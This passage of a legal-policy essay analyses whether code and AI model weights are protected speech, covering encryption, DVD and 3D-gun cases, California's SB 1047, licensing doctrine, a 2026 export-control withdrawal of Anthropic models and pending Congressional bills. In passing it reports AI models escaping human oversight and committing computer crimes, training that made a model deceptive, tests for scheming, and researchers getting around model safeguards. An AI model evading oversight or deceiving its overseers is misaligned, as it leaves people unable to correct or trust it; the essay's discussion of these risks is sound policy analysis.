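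Abelson then wrote the method as source code, a program in a language that people can read. A trained reader can also learn the method from this code. For a computer to carry out the method, other software must first translate the source code into object code, or compiled code, which is the ones and zeros that a processor executes directly. Some experienced programmers can read object code, but most people only run it.

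A reader can learn even less from weights. Someone could train a small neural network to estimate square roots by giving it thousands of examples, and the result would be a list of numbers that nobody chose individually. A reader couldn't find Heron's method in them. The weights also can't calculate an answer without a separate inference program, which people do write, to combine them with the user's input. A large language model has billions of weights, and someone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards.

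### The encryption and DVD cases

Opponents of limits on sharing models often rely on the slogan "code is speech", which grew out of three appeals court decisions between 1999 and 2001.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions. American export rules at the time treated encryption software as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued, the department dropped its claim that the paper needed one. The Commerce Department later took over the licensing. Its rules generally let a researcher send source code abroad in a printed book but required a licence to post the same text online.

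In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to strike down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. The majority replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a little "direct functionality" does not remove its protection as speech. The judges pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. Their point is stronger now that a language model can turn an English description into a working program.

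Snuffle was a favourable case for this argument. Bernstein wrote it to make a scientific and political point, which few developers could say of a finished model. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, a common mathematical tool, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption. His source code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

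The Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion less than five months after its release, in a brief order of 30 September announcing that a larger panel would rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules and the dispute became moot. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, though judges still cite it.

Both sides of the AI debate have also overstated what the Ninth Circuit decided about compiled code, or object code. Mark and Scher write that the court refused to treat object code as speech, but the judges expressly gave no opinion because the Snuffle case didn't involve any. On the other side, Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, compare weights to a player piano roll, which is protected even though only the instrument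 reads it. That comparison comes from the trial judge's 1996 ruling, and the appeals court did not adopt it.

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the code. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might stop him admitting foreign students to the class. The American Association of University Professors supported him with a brief arguing that code is most clearly protected when scholars use it to communicate.

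The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) went further than the Ninth Circuit had, and it remains good law in that court's four states. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function would matter later, when a court weighed the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. Because the government had just amended the rules, the judges sent the case back without weighing those reasons themselves. *Junger* therefore left open whether the government may require a license for source code.

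Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that this reasoning would protect almost anything. He wrote that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, and that a padlock is a better guide to how padlocks work than any book. Kerr is right that teaching value alone can't be the test. But his examples fit Junger rather badly, because Junger was a teacher posting text for his students to read.

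The third case concerned DeCSS, a program that people mostly wanted to run. A Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online wrote the program, which removed the encryption on DVDs so that users could copy the films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about it and posted both the source code and the object code. He testified that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in tools for breaking such protections.

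In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, including object code that a programmer can understand. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. The court nevertheless upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, because a program can act at the click of a mouse, while a recipe has no effect until someone understands it and decides to cook. The law applied to DeCSS because of what the program made a computer do, so the court treated the law as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

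A law aimed at what code does can still discourage research. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated software protecting digital music and faced threats of liability under the Act if he presented his findings.

### Gun files and other functional software

Courts have since tended to side with the government when software matters mainly for what it does. Shortly before *Corley*, the Second Circuit let regulators require registration from the sellers of a program that told people when to trade currency futures, because the sellers told customers to obey it "with no second-guessing". In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the copyright law that Corley had broken, again treating it as a content-neutral rule about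 what code does.

The longest dispute is over 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The State Department first used arms export rules to stop the company. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, citing national security, declined to suspend those rules while the case went on, and it did not decide whether the files were speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company later settled with the federal government. New Jersey's attorney general then sent a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, and that November the state made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun.

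The company lost in the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). All three judges agreed that code can be speech, but held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. They rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. If the First Amendment covered all code, they reasoned, the writers of ransomware would have a free speech claim too. Under the ruling, a court must consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

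The judges never applied that test to the gun files because the company's complaint lacked detail. It listed file types without explaining which of them could program a printer or what ideas they conveyed, and the company had declined a chance to add this information. New Jersey's ban therefore stands without a ruling on whether it violates the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because it confirmed that code can qualify for First Amendment protection. That is true for companies that can prove an expressive use, but the Sixth Circuit's rule would not have required that proof.

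Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to resolve this disagreement. It argues that the Sixth Circuit considers function only after deciding that code is speech, while the Third Circuit uses function to keep code out of the First Amendment at the start. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on 25 November. By 2 December the justices had not announced whether they would take the case.

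If the biologist challenged a ban on sharing her weights in a New Jersey court that followed the Third Circuit, she could avoid the gun company's mistake by describing the colleagues who would receive the weights, the published experiments they wanted to check, and what they expected to learn from the model's internal structure. A bare claim that weights have scientific value would probably fail. Even if she presented good evidence, the court might apply only intermediate scrutiny.

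### Whether weights are speech

One argument against protecting model weights as speech is that people do not read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, prints the Python source code for a toy model beside a sample of its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the numbers mean. He concludes that weights mainly make machines act, and that *Bernstein* does not support protecting them because it rested on how cryptographers read and discuss source code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat the release of weights as conduct. Mark and Scher would protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write and debate them, but not the weights.

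Rozenshtein anticipates the reply that scientific data can be as unreadable as weights. Nobody learns much from the raw output of a seismograph, yet it would be strange if the government could freely ban its publication. He answers that data describe something in the world, whereas people use weights chiefly to run a model. That distinction is less convincing for researchers who download a model to examine it. They study the weights themselves, using computational tools to find which parts of a network respond to a given idea.

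Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that language models deserve more protection than other software because they are made from language. He separates the algorithms, which are instructions, from the weights, which he regards as data encoding a huge body of speech. Developers choose that speech carefully, and the *Moody* majority protected people who compile other people's words. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese regulators seem to agree that models carry a point of view, since they inspect training data for political errors.

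Paradis compares unreadable model weights to the pits on a compact disc, which nobody can read either, though the music on the disc is still protected. But a disc player reproduces the song that the musician recorded, whereas a language model usually doesn't reproduce any particular text it learned from and can generate arguments for both sides of most questions. Paradis concedes that models abstract their contents far more than a disc does, and he sees no reason in existing law why that should matter. He has a point about the lack of a clear precedent, but courts may not extend the strongest protection to something so unlike a recording.

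His separation of algorithms from data also creates a problem for lawmakers. He would let them regulate dangerous algorithms more freely than weights, but the same inference program can run many different models. Whether a model can help an attacker break into a hospital's network depends largely on its weights, so a safety law that did not cover weights would miss most of what it was meant to control.

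Paradis is most persuasive about laws that depend on the content a model has learned to produce, such as a ban on releasing models trained on a disfavoured newspaper. A law that depends on a model's capabilities is closer to the one in *Corley*, where the judges accepted that code was speech but still applied intermediate scrutiny. The biologist, whose protein model falls outside Paradis's argument, might instead cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and sharing information is speech. The Third Circuit gave that remark little weight, noting that the justices had assumed the records were a mere commodity and had objected to the state's attempt to suppress certain marketing.

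A third argument is that restricting weights can restrict speech even if the weights themselves express nothing. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Paper and ink express nothing, but a government that controls them can control what people publish. People now use weights to write, translate, and make pictures. Chilson and Whitehair, of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, add that websites hosting models, companies running them, and developers building on them have their own speech interests.

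They also say their institute builds its tools on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, which costs less and so allows more experiments. The institute often takes positions on AI policy that may displease the large AI companies, and it does not want to depend on one of them. A group with its own copy can also keep using the same model if the developer changes or withdraws it, or if officials press the developer to alter its answers. This is a free-expression benefit of open release, and it would matter most to people whom a government or company wanted to silence.

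Open weights also help researchers. A scientist who can reach a model only through a company's servers can't inspect its internal structure, and the company may change the model before anyone can repeat her experiment. With the weights, she can inspect the model and keep an unchanged copy for repeat experiments. She can also retrain it on hospital records without sending them to the company.

Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. The government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code, and he thinks that limits on weights could sometimes violate users' rights. He replies that most people already use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. This reply works for ordinary uses such as drafting a letter, but it is weak for researchers who have to look inside the model. Under intermediate scrutiny, their need for the weights would weigh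 against a ban on all open release. A rule covering only the few most dangerous models would be easier to defend, especially since no one can recall weights once others have copied them.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 these arguments were applied to a specific bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which covered only models above high thresholds of computing power and cost. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, describes the version that the state senate passed that May. Under that version, a developer had to either certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, or take precautions to stop users from exploiting them.

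Critics said that this would end open release of the most capable models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, ban a user, or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Developers also feared liability for what strangers did after retraining a model, and smaller companies and universities feared losing the free models they built on. Over the summer, legislators addressed some of these complaints by replacing the certification with a duty to take reasonable care and limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. But the final bill still forbade releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale.

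Salib and colleagues disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that it was constitutional. They admitted that it would prevent some open releases, though only when a developer could not show that its model was reasonably safe. They expected a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*, because the restriction depended on what the weights enabled and not on any message in them. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters can't burn effigies until it ends. They said that, under their theory, California still could not reject every certification unread or set standards that no model could meet.

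This defence works well for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, because computers then do the damage, much as DeCSS unlocked a disc. It is harder to apply to a model that explains how to make a toxin. The *Corley* judges distinguished software from a recipe because a person has to read a recipe and act on it, and the toxin instructions are a recipe. A challenger would argue that the state was regulating the weights because of the words they could produce. The state would then have to rely on the arguments for requiring models to refuse to give weapon instructions. Those arguments are good, but they have to meet a stricter test if outputs are speech.

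Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to decide the question. He objected that the bill covered large models regardless of how people used them and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

### How current rules treat open weights

Lawmakers have mostly avoided direct limits on open release since then. California's 2025 disclosure law applies to large developers whether or not they share their weights, and it has no ban on release like the one in SB 1047. The 2025 law therefore raises questions about compelled disclosure more than about the freedom to share a model.

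The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, although they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not apply to models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk, which is difficult after release if thousands of people have copies. The Act does not ban open release of such models, but a developer that could not control the risk in any other way might have to keep the weights private.

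American federal policy has leaned towards openness under both parties. Chilson and Whitehair wrote their comments for a Commerce Department agency that was studying whether to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks. An export rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but it exempted published weights and so avoided a repeat of Bernstein's case. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models.

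The approval requirement that Mark and Scher favour would go much further and would bind universities as well as companies. They expect courts to uphold it even if models count as speech, provided the approval process has adequate safeguards.

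## Government approval before release

Under most American law, a developer may release an AI model without government approval but can be held liable for any harm it causes. A licensing law would require approval before release. Mark and Scher outline a licensing scheme modeled on existing regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then its production. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug in stages and monitors it for problems after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

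Under such a scheme, a company would apply before training a large model. It would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Evaluators would test the trained model for dangerous abilities. The company would then seek permission to sell access through an API, and might need separate permission to publish the weights. The agency could approve the release, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as requiring the model to decline more requests. If refused, the company could ask the agency to reconsider and then go to court.

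Critics compare government approval of AI models with the licensing of the press. Under the English system, the official who read a printer's text could demand changes, and readers never learned what they had missed. John Milton attacked licensing in *Areopagitica* (1644), and Parliament let the last licensing statute lapse in 1695. An agency that approved AI models would also see them before the public did. A company seeking quick approval might train its model to avoid lawful subjects that could annoy the agency. Outsiders would struggle to judge a refusal because they would never have used the model. Since people write with chatbots, refusing one model could affect far more speech than suppressing one book.

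The comparison with seventeenth-century licensing omits what the officials look for. Licensers looked for heresy and sedition, whereas a safety agency would check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But Mark and Scher's comparison with aircraft, drugs and reactors is also incomplete, because none of those products generates language.

### The law on licensing speech

The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech, on conditions it developed in cases about marches, films and adult businesses. Mark and Scher list four: the law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

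In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of the civil-rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth for marching without a permit in Alabama. The city commission could refuse a permit whenever it thought that public welfare, morals or convenience required it. The Court objected that, without a clear standard, officials could decide according to their opinion of the marchers. An AI law that let an agency refuse any model it considered "unsafe" would have the same fault.

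The rules on timing and proof come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court ruled for him because, under Maryland's system, an exhibitor whose film was banned had to file the lawsuit himself and might wait months for a ruling. It held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either issue a licence or go to court, where the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.

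In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Court considered a city's licences for adult bookshops and cinemas. The police chief had 30 days to decide but could not issue a licence until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises. The Court found the scheme defective because the inspectors had no deadline. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices, insisted on a time limit and prompt access to a court but excused the city from starting the lawsuit and carrying the burden of proof. She reasoned that Dallas was not judging particular films and that a business that needs a licence to operate has every incentive to sue. Three other justices would have kept the full *Freedman* rule. The burden on the government is therefore less settled than it appears in Mark and Scher's list, and an AI company has at least as much incentive to sue as a bookshop.

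Content-neutral permits face a looser rule. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana argued that the park district should have to go to court whenever it refused a permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The Court still required both adequate standards to guide officials and effective review by a court, so Mark and Scher go too far when they conclude that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards.

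A licensing law would need more than good procedure to survive. Maryland's censors could ban a film only if the film itself was unprotected, but an AI agency would withhold an entire model because of a few dangerous answers, even though nearly all its answers were lawful. The Court has been hostile to restraints that broad. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), it rejected a Texas law that let judges bar a cinema that had shown obscene films from showing future films that no court had yet found obscene. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close an adult bookshop where customers were engaging in prostitution, because the state was acting against what people did on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the sale of lawful books. By the same reasoning, the distinction between a model that carries out cyberattacks and one that explains how to make a toxin would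 also matter to licensing.

### Whether safety tests judge content

Mark and Scher argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or scheming, and do not censor ideas. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. They see stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions as closer to a ban on conduct than to censorship.

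A language model does almost everything by producing text. Mark and Scher acknowledge this, and they see a real chance that a court would call mandatory tests content-based. Suppose an agency places a model in a copy of a company's computer network and records whether it breaks in. The agency then asks the same model how to make a nerve agent and has a chemist grade the answer. The network test measures what the model does, even though the model acts by writing commands, while the chemist has to judge the content of an answer. If the agency reported the two results separately, a court could uphold a refusal to approve the model on the network test alone.

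The tests might also change what models say about harmless subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure computer code made it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, and they note that safety training can worsen a model's political biases. Retraining a model to pass a weapons test might therefore unintentionally change its answers about politics. Mark and Scher expect a better understanding of models to reduce such effects. Until then, an agency could compare a model's answers to lawful questions before and after the retraining and treat a large change as a defect.

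If a court applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that its tests were narrowly tailored. Mark and Scher rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), which upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for donations and explained that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. They suggest modelling the tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies, which describe the abilities each company regards as dangerous. Those policies would help show that the standards are workable, but they would be weaker evidence that no less restrictive rule would suffice, because a company may choose to be more cautious than the Constitution allows a government to be.

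Intermediate scrutiny would be much easier to satisfy. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe would surely count. Mark and Scher also point to a 2008 case in which prosecutors accused an Arizona engineer of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the court let the prosecution continue. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules would probably survive, and they are probably right about tests of what a model can do to a computer network. An approval scheme that grades a model's answers would need the same narrow limits as a duty to refuse weapon instructions.

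### The June 2026 withdrawal

The federal government has already kept models from the public without a licensing statute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump first delayed an executive order on reporting advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he signed a slimmer version. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

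Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The directive covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside" the country, as quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the directive also applied to foreign users and employees there. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

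Researchers had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and the White House regarded findings from Amazon as proof of a national-security problem. A senior official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, supported the decision but expected the parties to resolve the issue easily. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

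If releasing a model is protected speech, the June order did badly on all four safeguards. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, criticizes the government for acting on a third party's claim, without published criteria or notice, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic therefore had no public standard to meet. The restriction lasted only 19 days, which is quick for most agencies, but no deadline required the department to lift it by then. *Freedman* also requires the status quo to be preserved while a court decides, but the order changed it because Fable was already in public use.

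Court review was weak too. The 2018 statute behind most export controls exempts them from the ordinary procedures for challenging agency decisions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The burden of proof fell on Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to persuade officials in a series of tense calls and failed. In an opinion that was later withdrawn, the judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case found similar faults in the 1990s export rules, which gave officials a vague national-security standard, set no time limit once an application reached the president, and barred court review. Their reasoning fits the June order closely.

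The government's best argument is that it was controlling a hacking tool rather than a publication. A court that agreed might apply *Thomas* and excuse the government from the burden of proof, but the order would still lack the standards that *Thomas* requires. The government would avoid these licensing rules only if the court found that releasing the models was not expression at all. Even then, American users might claim they had lost access to information. An emergency could justify acting before a hearing, but it would be a weaker excuse for publishing no criteria afterwards.

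EFF's June article *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* objected most strongly to the selective treatment. It argued that rival models had similar hacking abilities, yet the government offered their makers a voluntary programme. It also said the controls kept defenders from using the best tools to find and fix software flaws. EFF accepted that the real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. Its observation that competitors were catching up undermines the case for a ban on one company's models, but it could equally support a rule that applied to every company.

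*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warned that unexplained controls would make companies slower to release new models. All software has flaws that need patching, so finding one gives a developer little idea when the government will step in. A published licensing rule would at least reduce that uncertainty. Only days earlier, Amodei himself had called for a power to block dangerous models, in an essay quoted in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?* (SE Gyges, 2026). He wanted third-party assessments, a short list of risks that could justify a block, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order had no published limits to provide that protection.

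### A voluntary framework

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards a general launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only.

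The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentator had already objected to classifying the details because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government's demands have continued to grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills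 yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

A government programme can violate the First Amendment even if it is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it wrote to distributors naming titles it found objectionable. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated the arrangement as an unlawful system of prior restraint. Officials may still ask for help and try to persuade, so a challenger to the AI framework would have to show that a reasonable company would have understood the request as a threat. The export controls of 12 June are good evidence that it would have. Altman's public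 account is less helpful to a challenger because he presented the delay as something his company and the government were resolving together.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Conner imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. He also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release, and cites Trump's order against "woke AI" as a reason for concern. Conner offers no evidence that either abuse has happened. But the clear-standards rule exists because courts cannot easily detect favouritism when officials have never had to state their criteria.

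Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called for test cases, but a suitable plaintiff may be hard to find. Companies have the clearest injury, but they need the government's goodwill for their next release, and a dispute may end once the model goes on sale. A security researcher or publisher who had lost access could sue as a listener and would have less to fear. That plaintiff would still have to prove that the government had caused the loss, which the framework's secrecy would make difficult.

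### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic was already suing the government when the June order was issued. It had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which, according to EFF, effectively barred agencies and government contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic's lawsuit, *Anthropic v. Department of War*, alleges that the designation was retaliation for its public position.

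To prove retaliation, Anthropic has to show that it said something the First Amendment protects and that officials punished it for saying so. It does not have to show that weights or chatbot answers are speech. The government can answer that it would have acted the same way without that speech. It may also decline to buy a model whose maker forbids the uses it wants. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which concerned a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county's leaders, the Supreme Court held that government may not end a contract to punish the contractor's speech. A designation that also discourages other contractors from dealing with the company goes well beyond declining to buy.

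A court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the sanctions from taking effect while the case continued. The injunction reflects the judge's early view of the case and does not settle whether the Pentagon retaliated. EFF, which had supported the request for the injunction, filed another brief for Anthropic on 18 June. By then, R Street reported, Anthropic had also asked a federal appeals court for a stay. The administration was still defending the designation in federal court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

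EFF presents the export controls as a further step in the same campaign, but allows that they may have been only a misguided security measure. The timing and the focus on one company support its suspicion. However, officials could point to Amazon's findings, and the models returned within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Published criteria would have made the government's motive much easier to judge, because a court could have checked whether the government applied them to Anthropic's competitors.

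### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised controls with a statute. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the scheme and rely on independent organisations to evaluate the models. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake.

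The bill would correct the most obvious defect of the June order, since developers would know in advance that they needed permission. Whether it satisfied the four safeguards would depend on its details. A power to refuse any model that posed an "unacceptable risk" would leave officials almost as free as Birmingham's commissioners. Published tests with passing scores would leave them less discretion. A deadline for the regulator would achieve little if the outside evaluators could take as long as they liked, as the inspectors could in Dallas. Court review is the easiest condition to meet. Unless Congress provides otherwise, ordinary administrative law lets a company challenge a refusal and a judge order an agency to make an unreasonably delayed decision.

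The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with safety regulation. Drug companies must prove that their products are safe, and Mark and Scher want AI developers to do the same, yet their list of safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal. A statute could require the developer to supply test results and a safety case, and require the agency to prove in court that this evidence revealed a serious danger. If the MONITOR Act let the agency refuse a model simply because its developer had not proved it safe, the act would fail the full *Freedman* test. It might survive if a court considered the licence content-neutral or followed Justice O'Connor's opinion in the Dallas case.

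Any approval scheme must also settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's staffing. This is the right default from a free-speech standpoint, because official delay can't silence anyone, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through. Mark and Scher likewise worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI. More staff would ease the conflict, as would a short extension that the agency had to justify to a judge.

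Two other proposals would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators, as the MONITOR Act does, but sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), shows that a statute can define danger fairly precisely. It defined catastrophic risk as the risk that a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Officials would still have to predict whether a model would contribute to such an incident, but they could not block a model because its answers were offensive.

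The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. This timing is awkward for the bill's defenders because, for more than a year, the government could stop models without most of the standards and testing rules in force.

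### Harm that nobody can reverse

Courts applying the First Amendment prefer punishment after publication, which assumes that a later remedy will do some good. Supporters of approval doubt that this assumption holds for the most capable models. Mark and Scher observe that American safety rules have usually followed disasters. The government created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, and Congress reformed financial regulation only after the Great Recession had done most of its damage. People can learn from an air crash and make flying safer, but Mark and Scher argue that humanity might get no second chance with a system more intelligent than humans.

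The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a related case for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations in a September letter to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations. The groups cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and even committed computer crimes, and argued that voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow.

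The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It is weaker for models that stay on their developer's servers, because they can be switched off, as Anthropic did with two models in June on the government's order. Suspension can still come too late, since a criminal who has already obtained a working attack on a hospital's network keeps it. But letting the government suspend hosted models quickly would prevent some of the same harm as advance approval while restricting less speech, and under strict scrutiny the government would have to explain why that was not enough. The government could explain this more easily for open-weight models, but an approval rule limited to those models would most burden the researchers who need to examine the weights.

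The ARI letter and the SAFE AI Act would extend testing to models that a company uses only internally. A model could break out of its developer's systems before anyone applied to release it, so a licence required only at release would come too late. The free-speech objection is also weaker at this stage because there is not yet a public audience for the government to cut off, though the company might say that it uses the model to write or do research.

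## Required publication of safety information

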